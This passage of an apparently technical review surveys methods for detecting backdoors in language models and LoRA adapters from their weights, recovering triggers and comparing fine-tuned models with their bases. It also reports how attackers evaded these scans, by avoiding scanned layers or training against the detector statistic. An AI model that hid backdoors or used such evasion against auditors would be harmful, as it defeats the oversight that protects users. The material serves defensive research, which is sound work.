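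The classifier sometimes works even when the trigger changes. In a separate experiment with small networks trained on pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the classifier on one trigger pattern and tested it on another, and it reached AUCs of 0.83 to 1.00. These networks started from random weights, so the same hidden unit could end up in a different position in each one. Comparing weights by position therefore makes little sense, and the standard version, which does so, scored between 0.45 and 0.63. The successful version sorted the weights in each block by size before comparing them. Sorting discards the position of every weight, so this version detects a change in the overall distribution of weights but can't show which connections changed.

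### Why larger models are harder

In round 9, which covered language tasks, each of nine classifiers was trained on only about 23 models, and many did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the released test models to the training set, the average AUC on other held-out models was 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection worked better for Electra and DistilBERT, which are less complex, than for RoBERTa.

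Huster and colleagues see this as support for an earlier conjecture about spare capacity. If a network needs all its weights for its ordinary task, adding a backdoor has to disturb some of them, whereas a network with spare capacity can store one without much disturbance. They suggest training models no bigger than their task requires, so that tampering is easier to see. Results from three architectures on one task are weak evidence for the conjecture, and a general-purpose language model has no single task to size it for.

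Reese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole programme. They report that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models with reference sets, but that the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large, complex models. They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew, though it takes far more computing power.

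They also describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible text inputs and because triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. The number of inputs is an obstacle for methods that search through them, but it doesn't directly affect a classifier that reads weights. The difficulties for such a classifier are weak traces and a shortage of labelled models.

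TrojAI also found that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that work like backdoors. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, for example, the model may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it. So a "clean" label in these collections means only that nobody deliberately inserted a backdoor.

### Poisoned LoRA adapters

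Collecting hundreds of poisoned copies of a large language model would be expensive, but small add-ons called LoRA adapters are much cheaper to train. An adapter leaves the base model's weights alone and adds an update to some of its matrices:

ΔW = BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is the adapter's *rank*. At rank 16, an update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People share adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, and each adapter file contains exactly the weight difference an auditor wants to inspect.

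Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule. Mapping one trigger to one response should need only one strong direction in ΔW, whereas an ordinary task should need many. They measure this with five statistics, most of which use the update's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the strengths of the simple pieces that make up the matrix:

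- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the total size of the update
- energy concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- spectral entropy, −Σ p ln p, where each p is one singular value divided by the sum of them all
- kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

An update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64. One with singular values 4, 3 and 3 has a concentration of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09. On this theory, the first update looks more like a backdoor.

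In the first edition of the paper, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues summed the updates to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and computed the five statistics once, on the total. They trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, and the resulting classifier correctly labeled 49 of 50 clean test adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. In the later edition, they computed the statistics separately for each attention matrix, which gives 20 numbers per adapter, and separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 3 billion parameters.

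| | First edition | Later edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama | Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Features | 5, from the summed update | 20, five per attention matrix |
| Accuracy on held-out adapters | 97% | 100% |
| Effect of adapter rank | Ranks 8 and 32 obscure the signal | Modest; the choice of layer matters more |

Keeping the matrices separate is sensible, because adding them can cancel out opposite changes and mix a marked matrix with three unmarked ones. The later edition also weakens the original explanation, which was the idea of one dominant direction. In the first edition, kurtosis and energy concentration together carried about 80% of the classifier's weight, which fitted that idea. In the later edition, the most informative statistic differs across the three model families. Adapters also group mainly by the family of their base model rather than by whether they contain a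 backdoor, so there is no universal signature of poisoning.

The perfect score comes from a narrow test. The training and test adapters had the same two types of trigger (either a rare token, or a particular phrase or context), and each adapter changed only layer 21. The researchers had picked that layer because the signal was strong there. On a combined index of separability from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79, compared with 0.27 for layer 3 and 0.07 for layer 9. The researchers also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who does could spread the update over more directions, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work then.

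A detector that flags none of 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 6%, which matters on a site with hundreds of thousands of adapters. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters are poisoned. At the first edition's error rates, the detector would catch 96 of them but also flag about 2,000 clean adapters, so only about 1 in 22 flagged adapters would contain a backdoor.

One experiment in the later edition tried to identify the payload from an adapter's weights, as well as whether the adapter was poisoned. The researchers took the strongest direction of the output matrix's update and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it promoted most. They then recorded the rank of the payload, a word beginning with "HACK", or 21 if it was absent. The average was 21 for clean adapters, 20.35 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, and 4.75 when 5% were. Heavy poisoning can thus make a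 payload readable from the weights, but light poisoning left almost no sign of it, and the researchers already knew which word to look for.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2025) built a much larger collection of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters and a detector, *PEFTGuard*, which feeds the raw query and value updates from every layer into a neural network. It detected nearly 100% of backdoors in most settings. Auditors also need to know how these detectors handle unfamiliar attacks, and PEFTGuard's developers report that it transfers to attacks outside its training set.

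In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically on the same collection. For each attention head in each layer, their own detector computes 16 statistics on each of the query update, the value update and their sum. That makes about 49,000 features for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, while PEFTGuard uses more than a billion raw values. They trained each detector on one type of attack and tested it on others, using Llama-2-7B adapters that classify news stories. The triggers were an inserted sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure or a style of writing.

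| Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUC, Pitzalis and colleagues | AUC, *PEFTGuard* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted sentence | Inserted sentence | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Inserted sentence | Rare words | 0.829 | 0.670 |
| Sentence structure | Rare words | 0.601 | 0.722 |
| Writing style | Sentence structure | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Both detectors are almost perfect on attacks they were trained on. On other attacks, the result depends heavily on the combination of the training attack and the attack in the audited model, and an auditor can't know in advance which combination applies. A detector trained on several attacks should detect a wider range, but it could still miss a new one.

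Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the five-statistic detector from the first edition of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' paper. Its AUCs were mostly between 0.37 and 0.64, even in some cases where it was trained and tested on the same attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the original researchers chose layer 21 for a different model and trained their adapters only at that layer, and because the larger collection supplies only two of the four attention matrices. Still, the low AUCs show how much the 97% depended on the original set-up.

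### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters

The best-known evidence that detection gets harder with scale comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Lelle trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 models into security filters, which label prompts as attacks or as harmless. In the poisoned versions, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the filter label attacks as harmless. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for the phrase to work every time.

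Lelle's weight-based detector needs no trained classifier, only a cut-off taken from clean adapters. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, it computes

size = ‖BA‖ / √(number of inputs × number of outputs)

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, so it is high when the update is large in some matrices and small in others.

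At 1.5 billion parameters, this score separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones with an AUC of 1.000, the best of 19 candidate statistics. The clean scores ran from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and the poisoned scores started at 1.062, so the gap between the groups was only about a third as wide as the clean group's range.

At 7 billion parameters, the AUC fell to 0.645, and none of the 19 statistics exceeded 0.70. The best statistic caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. With only 4 clean adapters, an AUC of 0.645 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the true AUC could be anywhere from worse than guessing to about 0.9. Even so, separation was clearly no longer perfect, since 11 of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one.

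Lelle attributes the fall mainly to random variation between training runs. Each run has a *seed*, a number that fixes its random choices. At 7 billion parameters, every adapter with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵) and every adapter with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42, whether or not it was poisoned. Poisoning shifted the average score by 4.2 standard deviations of the clean scores in the smaller model, but by only 0.26 in the larger one. The shift was about nine times smaller in the larger model, and the standard deviation was roughly twice as large.

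The data support this account, but they don't show exactly where the noise comes from. Lelle attributes it to how the adapter's weights were initialised, although the same seed also controlled the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. This makes little difference to an auditor, because the person who uploads an adapter doesn't usually say which seed they used.

Lelle also considers whether four clean adapters were too few, and concludes that they were not, because adding more could only raise the cut-off. That is right for a cut-off that allows no false alarms, but more clean adapters would still make the AUC more reliable.

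Another possible explanation, though probably not the main one, is that the larger model had received less poison. Most of its poisoned adapters had 15 poisoned examples or fewer, while those in the smaller model's main test had 15 to 24. But in the smaller model, single adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored above the clean range. In the larger one, adapters with 15 had the same average score as clean ones, even though their backdoors worked 96% of the time.

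The size of the model can't be the whole explanation either. Pitzalis and colleagues and *PEFTGuard* both achieved almost perfect separation on a 7-billion-parameter model when the attack was familiar. They combined thousands of features and learned from many labelled adapters, whereas Lelle tested one summary number at a time. Lelle's result shows that a simple statistic can stop working at 7 billion parameters, and Lelle suggests combining several as a next step. Differences in how the attacks were carried out may also have contributed, since the two sets of adapters learned different tasks from different data.

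The cut-offs don't transfer well even between adapters for the same model. The cut-off that Lelle set on rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can fix this by reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and setting the cut-off with clean adapters of the same rank.

A change of model family is harder to handle. On Llama 3.2 1B, the score that had worked on the smaller Qwen model had an AUC of 0.556, while the average size of the updates separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. That test had only 3 adapters of each kind, so an uninformative statistic would rank all the poisoned ones highest by chance 1 time in 20. With many candidate statistics, a perfect score for some of them is weak evidence.

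### The mark and the mechanism

Lelle also concludes that the single-direction theory behind Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector is wrong, because statistics that measure concentration in a few singular directions had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 in the smaller Qwen model. That conclusion is too strong, since spectral entropy in the MLP matrices reached an AUC of 0.917 and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the theory predicts. The two studies also used different adapters. Lelle's changed every layer and included the MLPs, so a backdoor could be in many more places.

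One of Lelle's experiments shows how little a weight statistic may reveal about a backdoor's mechanism. In the smaller model, poisoning enlarged the updates to the MLPs more than those to the attention heads. The largest increase, 2.9%, was in the *gate* matrices, which help determine how strongly each neuron activates, so anyone reading the weights would have looked for the backdoor there.

To test this, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 prompts containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Without replacement, the backdoor worked on 73% of the prompts. Replacing gate outputs reduced this rate to 10% at best. Replacing the outputs of the *down* matrices, through which the MLP writes to the residual stream, reduced it to 3%, although their updates had grown by only 1.9%. Replacing the attention heads' value outputs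 never brought it below 47%.

The weight statistic identified the right kind of component but ranked the matrices in the wrong order. The experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, so the exact order may vary. It also required prompts containing the trigger, which an auditor with only the detector's output would not have.

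## Recovering a trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned model

An auditor who knew the trigger could write the triggered prompts that experiments like Lelle's require. Several methods search the weights for the trigger. They rank every token in the vocabulary by how much fine-tuning changed the model's handling of it, and return a word or a short list, not a circuit.

### Tokens whose embeddings moved

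The simplest place to look for a trigger is the embedding matrix. Fine-tuning moves a token's vector mainly when the token appears in the training text. A trigger appears far more often in poisoned data than in normal text, so its vector should move unusually far.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used this idea to clean up fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early transformer that developers often fine-tune to classify text. Common words also move a long way, so their method, E-PUR, divides each word's shift by the logarithm of f, the number of times the word occurs in a large body of normal text:

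score = ‖new embedding − original embedding‖ / log( max(f, 20) )

For the same shift, a word with a count of 20 or less scores 4.6 times as high as a word with a count of one million. In one model that classified sentence sentiment, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1.

E-PUR restores the original embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words without trying to identify the trigger. Zhang and colleagues combined this with an existing defence that prunes the model and retrains it briefly on clean text. For three attacks that tamper with embeddings directly, the average success rate fell from 100% to about 11%. Four attacks that relied on poisoned data alone still worked every time, presumably because the rest of the network had learned to respond to the trigger's original embedding.

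*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Each copy refused harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a secret string. The top two of the 12 valid entries narrowed the search by comparing embeddings across the five copies. The winning team compared each model with the other four and kept only tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons. This reduced the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth. A list of 62 tokens allows about 900 million five-token sequences, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary, so the team could search by running the model.

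The runner-up recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. For the second phrase, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out in the embeddings. The runner-up guessed the rest, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English. The winning team also found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no token with it, so a string that elicits harmful answers isn't necessarily the one the attacker planted.

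As Rando and colleagues point out, an auditor is unlikely to have several copies of a model that started from the same embeddings and contain different triggers. The auditor could instead compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this on five fully fine-tuned models with 4 billion parameters, and the highest-ranked trigger token in each came between 40th and 8,106th out of 72,558. Comparing copies with each other may work better because they trained on the same ordinary text, so most of the shifts due to that text cancel.

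None of these methods works if fine-tuning leaves the embeddings unchanged, because every token's shift is then zero and there is nothing to rank. This is common, since LoRA adapters usually don't modify the embeddings.

### Scoring the layers that read the token

In a single-author preprint from November 2026, the independent researcher Khilar froze the embeddings in every model, so any trace of the trigger had to be in the layers. The models answer questions about capital cities, and the user often suggests an answer. A clean model gives the right answer whatever the user suggests, but a poisoned model agrees with the user, right or wrong, if the prompt begins with the trigger.

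The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the poisoned models' training examples. The training data also contained *decoys*, equally frequent prefixes that share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". Without decoys, a method could succeed just by detecting that the model had learned to read some prefix. This could happen with Petrowitsch and colleagues' trigger score, ΔW_r, which also ranked triggers highly in control models that were trained on the trigger but had no backdoor.

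Khilar's method has six steps:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placing each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year". At each layer, record the vector that the layer's input matrices receive and average it over the openings. This gives x[k], the typical input for token k at that layer.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base from the suspect's weights to get ΔW.
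3. Compute a raw score σ(k), the average length of ΔW x[k] over the input matrices at one *site*. A site is either the attention heads' query, key and value matrices in one layer or the MLP's input matrices in one layer.
4. Compute the same raw score for every pair among five other clean fine-tunes. The ten pairs give each token its own null distribution, and the standardised score is z(k) = (σ(k) − average over clean pairs) / (standard deviation over clean pairs).
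5. Keep each token's highest z across ten early sites, the attention and MLP sites in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.
6. Return the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters and nothing else.

The auditor never runs the suspect model and runs the base model only in the first step. That step takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse its results for every suspect model with the same base.

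Suppose fine-tuning created the toy neuron from earlier by changing its input weights from 0 to 2t, and the clean fine-tune left them at 0. Then ΔW x has length 2 for the trigger and 0.6 for an ordinary token that overlaps the trigger by 0.3. The neuron's bias and ReLU don't enter the calculation, so the neuron contributes to the raw score even if no test prompt activates it. Subtraction also cancels the base model's existing connections, including their interference.

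### Why the scores need a null distribution

The raw score is a poor guide to the trigger because fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions. Across all tokens, the raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. A token can score highly in a suspect model simply because it scores highly in every fine-tune.

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 10 in the suspect and averages 9.5 over the clean pairs, while "ledger" has a raw score of 4 and averages 1. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw ranking puts "the" first, but the standardised ranking puts "ledger" first, with a score of 6 compared with 1 for "the".

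Khilar calls this the most important step and says that the method recovers nothing without it. In one comparison on three backdoored models, the standardised score found the trigger in all three and the raw score in none. The preprint also reports earlier experiments, where the results were more mixed. A simpler raw score found a trigger token in 11 of 12 models based on SmolLM2-360M and in all 3 based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in none of the 3 based on GPT-2-medium or the 3 based on Pythia-410M. Raw scores can therefore work, but an auditor can't know in advance when they will.

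The clean fine-tuned models don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. The method still recovered the trigger in all 6 models used for development when the null distribution came from models trained on an unrelated task.

The typical inputs in the first step also matter, but less. In a test on 12 models, some from attackers who had avoided the earliest layers, the method ranked an exact trigger token first in 10. When Khilar ran the base model on each token without an opening, the count fell to 7.

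### The "Quartz ledger:" case

SmolLM2 splits "Quartz ledger:" into the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without any information about the phrase, its length or whether a backdoor existed.

Khilar expects an auditor could then try obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes, which may be optimistic for this phrase. The decoys trained the model to answer honestly after "Safety ledger:", so "ledger" alone may have no effect, and there are about 2.4 billion possible pairs of tokens to put in front of it. Other high-ranking tokens might supply the missing word. Either way, the auditor has to run the suspect model to confirm a guess.

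One recovered token can be useful even without the rest of the phrase. For six models with other two-word triggers, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before running the model. Attack success fell from 100% to 5% on average, and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall.

### Results on new triggers

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing and then applied it to trigger phrases created afterwards. The procedure ranked an exact trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, 8 based on SmolLM2-360M and 6 on GPT-2-medium. These two architectures normalise the residual stream and arrange their attention matrices differently, so the result doesn't depend on one model's design.

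The 14 models contain only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained two or three models on each phrase with different random seeds. Counting each phrase once gives six successes out of six, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% at the 95% confidence level. Khilar had also used the two phrases in the GPT-2 models to help choose which layers to scan, so only the 8 SmolLM2 models test the whole procedure on new triggers.

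The method also succeeded in all 6 models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar reports these results separately because that model learned the task poorly, with its clean versions answering only 57% of questions correctly.

The same score can also be used just to detect whether a backdoor is present. Khilar set the cut-off at the highest score from clean models that were not used in the null distribution. Every backdoored model exceeded it, but so did 2 of 6 clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged all 50 backdoored models in that test. With only 6 clean models, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The margin was also narrower outside SmolLM2. On Qwen, some backdoored models scored only 1.34 times the cut-off,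 which came from a single clean model.

### Why better calibration made recovery worse

A z of 5 is more surprising at some sites than at others, because a clean model's highest score ranges from 0.9 at the quietest site to 14.7 at the noisiest. Taking the highest score across sites can therefore favor a noisy site with no trace of the trigger over a quiet site with a clear one. In one model, scanning only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first, but scanning layers 0 to 20 missed it.

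Khilar tried the natural fix, dividing each site's scores by the highest score a clean model produces there, but trigger recovery from ordinary backdoors fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The change hurt in six of the nine test conditions and helped in none.

The likely reason is that sites that change a lot during fine-tuning produce both more noise and more signal. In the MLPs, the highest clean scores averaged 9.3 in layers 0 to 8, where the trigger's trace usually is, and 3.3 in layers 10 to 20, so dividing by these scores penalises the informative layers. At a single site, one clean model's highest score could also be 2.3 to 3.0 times another's, which is too much variation for a handful of clean models to give a reliable estimate. An auditor who scores circuits across many layers would probably face the same problem when choosing a cut-off.

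### Attackers who anticipate the scan

Khilar also trained models as an attacker might if they knew an auditor would read the weights. The table gives the results for SmolLM2 and GPT-2 together.

| What the attacker did | Exact trigger token ranked first |
| --- | --- |
| Took no precautions | 14 of 14 |
| Avoided the earliest layers | 12 of 14 |
| Avoided the earliest layers and disguised this with further clean training | 10 of 12 |
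| Used a different learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Avoided every scanned layer | 4 of 8 |
| Avoided every scanned layer and disguised this | 0 of 16 |
| Trained against the statistic | 0 of 2 |

The scan catches most attackers who avoid only the earliest layers, because the trace moves into later layers that the scan still covers. But the rows aren't independent. The two misses in the second row and the two in the third involve the same phrase, "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned words such as "hawk" or "folder". Khilar also chose the range of layers after seeing where the trace moves when an attacker avoids the first six, so those rows are not a clean test.

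Earlier versions of the method used the size of the suspect model's weight changes to decide where to scan. An attacker controls those sizes and can use them to steer the scan to the wrong place. One such rule recovered nothing from 10 disguised models. Khilar concludes that the choice of layers should depend on the suspect model as little as possible. The final rule checks only whether a site has changed at all.

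The class of attacker that reduced recovery to 0 of 16 had two versions. One destroyed the backdoor in 4 of 8 models, but the other left all 8 backdoors fully working.

When the attacker trained against the statistic, recovery failed for both phrases at all four strengths Khilar tried, while attack success stayed at 100% and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%. The attacker did not need the cryptography that the undetectability theorems rely on.

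In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual site, though it no longer had the highest score overall. Khilar suggests reporting one candidate per site, which would give ten tokens. That may not be enough, because the site identified for one of the two phrases is in layer 12, outside the standard scan. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause on clean models, and an attacker could also train against that list.

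### A trace of the trigger is not its circuit

In the experiment that matters most for circuit extraction, Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model. This should have disabled the backdoor if those weights contained its mechanism. Attack success remained at 97%, so the scores identify the trigger from weights that the backdoor barely depends on.

The mechanism appears to be spread redundantly across the early layers. Resetting four consecutive layers never disabled the backdoor. When Khilar reset layers cumulatively, it took 7, 9 and 15 layers to disable the backdoor in three models. The standard scan covers only the input matrices of every other early layer, so resetting those matrices leaves many changed weights in place.

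So the backdoor doesn't depend on the scanned weights, but they could still contain one of several redundant copies of the mechanism. Testing that would require copying only the changes to those weights into a clean model and checking whether the backdoor appears.

The trace can also remain in the weights after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model, an attempt to disguise the attack had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. A high score therefore indicates that fine-tuning treated a token unusually, whether or not the token still activates a backdoor.

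Khilar notes that Minder and colleagues had similarly found that another data-free score, based on differences in norms, was unrelated to causal importance.

Khilar edited layers 0 to 5 so that their input matrices ignored the direction of the recovered token. Across 17 development models, this cut attack success from 100% to 14% on average, whereas an extra round of clean fine-tuning left it at 99%. This need not contradict the reset result, because the base model's weights can still process "ledger" as an ordinary word and pass it on to later layers, while the edited weights largely can't. The edit therefore probably works much like deleting the word from the prompt, which was slightly more effective in a direct comparison. Blocking the trigger from entering the network doesn't show which components respond to it. Editing out a random token also reduced attack success, to 65%, so the effect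 wasn't fully specific to the trigger.

A circuit for "Quartz ledger:" would have to show how the model combines "Quartz" with "ledger", since the model answers honestly after "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". It would also have to show how that combination makes the model agree with the user. Khilar's method scores one token at a time on the input side, so it reveals neither the combination nor its effect on the model's answer.

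Khilar tried one score that comes closer to circuit extraction, based on the change in the combined query-key matrix W_QK. It didn't work, but Khilar later found an error in how the code handled positions and now considers the idea untested.

A recovered token could still help an auditor find the circuit. Once the auditor has guessed and confirmed the whole phrase, they can run ACDC on prompts that contain it, using prompts with similar harmless phrases as the corrupted prompts. This approach would still need test data to extract the circuit, though not to find the trigger.

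### How far the result extends

All the models learned the same artificial task with the same payload, and one in eight training examples contained the trigger. A real attacker might hide far fewer poisoned examples in a larger and more varied dataset, which could leave a much weaker trace in the weights.

The main tests used models with at most half a billion parameters. In an early experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the raw score ranked the best trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardised score at that size. Lelle's simpler statistic separated poisoned from clean adapters at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, so success on small models is weak evidence about large ones. The method also scans a fixed range of layers, and nobody has tested how that range should change in a deeper model.

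The final filter discards digits and words of one or two letters, so the method could never return the "2024" that activated the Sleeper Agents models. Khilar hasn't measured how often the filter would remove a correct trigger. The preprint also doesn't compare the method with trigger searches that run the suspect model.

Finally, the auditor needs the base model, which must be free of the backdoor, and about six clean fine-tunes of it. If a company releases only its finished model, outsiders don't have the base.

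## Recovering the hidden behaviour by comparing two models

An auditor who can't find a backdoor's trigger can look for its payload, the behaviour that the trigger sets off. Fine-tuning a model to write flawed code or bring up whales must change what it writes, and comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model may reveal that change without a triggered prompt. The comparison can use the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or the scores they give to possible next tokens. These methods all return directions or words rather than circuits.

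### Directions in the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare the matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream, namely the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix. They split each matrix's weight difference by singular value decomposition, as Merullo and colleagues did with attention heads, and put the strongest piece (the largest σ) first:

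ΔW = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is an input pattern that fine-tuning taught the matrix to respond to, and u₁ is what the matrix now writes in response.

Suppose fine-tuning created the toy neuron from earlier by changing its output weights from 0 to 3p, where p has length 1. If nothing else changed, ΔW has a single piece with strength 3, u₁ is the payload direction p, and v₁ picks out that neuron. The decomposition finds p even if no test prompt activates the neuron. Real fine-tunes change much more than this, but repeated training on one input produces a change with only one piece, and a trigger that recurs in many training examples produces a change fairly close to that.

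Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions u from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer. They get this far without running any model, but to find out what the directions do, they run the suspect model on real conversations.

### Using the directions as a monitor

For each direction, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the residual stream over a large set of ordinary conversations. It flags any later conversation whose similarity falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%.

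Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method on 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. The monitor flagged every triggered conversation in six of them, and 99.8%, 93% and 67% in the others. They summarise the range as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 67%. The model with the 67% rate responded to any one of three triggers, and they attribute the low rate to two of these, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with rarer words, the rate rose only to 70%, so common words can't be the main reason. With the rarer words, the monitor did flag more conversations before the model started its answer (53%, up from 27%).

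The monitor could protect a deployed model, because an attacker has to use the trigger at some point. An audit before deployment is harder. The auditor can read the conversations at the ends of each range, but these will reveal a backdoor only if some of them contain the trigger.

This kind of audit did reveal other effects of fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in the third. Removing the flagged directions while this third model answered raised its biology score from 31% to 56%, compared with 64% before unlearning, so the model had kept much of the knowledge. This recovery required a looser cut-off, which raised the false-alarm rate to 8.5%.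 Knowledge was harder to recover from the Harry Potter model, which attributed the books to R. L. Stine when its flagged directions were removed.

They also ran three publicly released chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on a million conversations. A language model summarised the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Only Qwen had directions for political content, some of it Chinese political essays. Qwen also had 26 directions involving emoji, while OLMo had 1 and Llama had 2, and it used emoji in 50% of test answers where they would be appropriate.

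The number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour, since OLMo used emoji in 26% of its answers and Llama in 6%. The directions also miss some training content, such as politics, which appeared in about 2–4% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning examples but in none of its summaries. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change how a model behaves.

An auditor without the base model can decompose the suspect model's own weights instead of ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others.

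### Comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models' activations on the same web text. Its method, the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL), subtracts the base model's residual stream from the suspect model's at the middle layer, then averages the difference over 10,000 texts, separately for each of the first five token positions.

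ADL converts each average difference into words in two ways. The *logit lens* applies the unembedding directly to the difference, as if the middle layer were the last. *Patchscope* inserts the difference into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, and records what the model predicts. ADL also adds the difference to the suspect model's residual stream while that model answers unrelated questions, which pushes the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

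Minder and colleagues gave this material to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. Some had been trained on false facts about baking, some on risky financial advice, and some to hide a secret word in a guessing game. With five queries to each pair of models, the agent identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 queries but no ADL results did so in 39%. But none of the 33 models had a planted trigger, so this doesn't show that ADL can find a dormant mechanism.

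The trace probably comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always leaning towards baking. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the suspect model's activation along the trace with the base model's. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace, and when there was as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the agent on average no longer identified the subject. Broad chat training left almost no trace.

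Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the two models' outputs. For each token v after a text x, they compute

Δ(v) = (suspect's logit for v after x) − (base model's logit for v after x)

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position. They then rank tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. A consistent increase can show up in this ranking even if it's too small to affect what the model writes. For example, raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million adds about 6.9 to its logit relative to the other tokens, but nobody reading the model's answers would notice.

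Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every tested ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning text, up to 2:1. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. The top tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs, and an auditor without it couldn't tell from the word alone what the model believes about chocolate.

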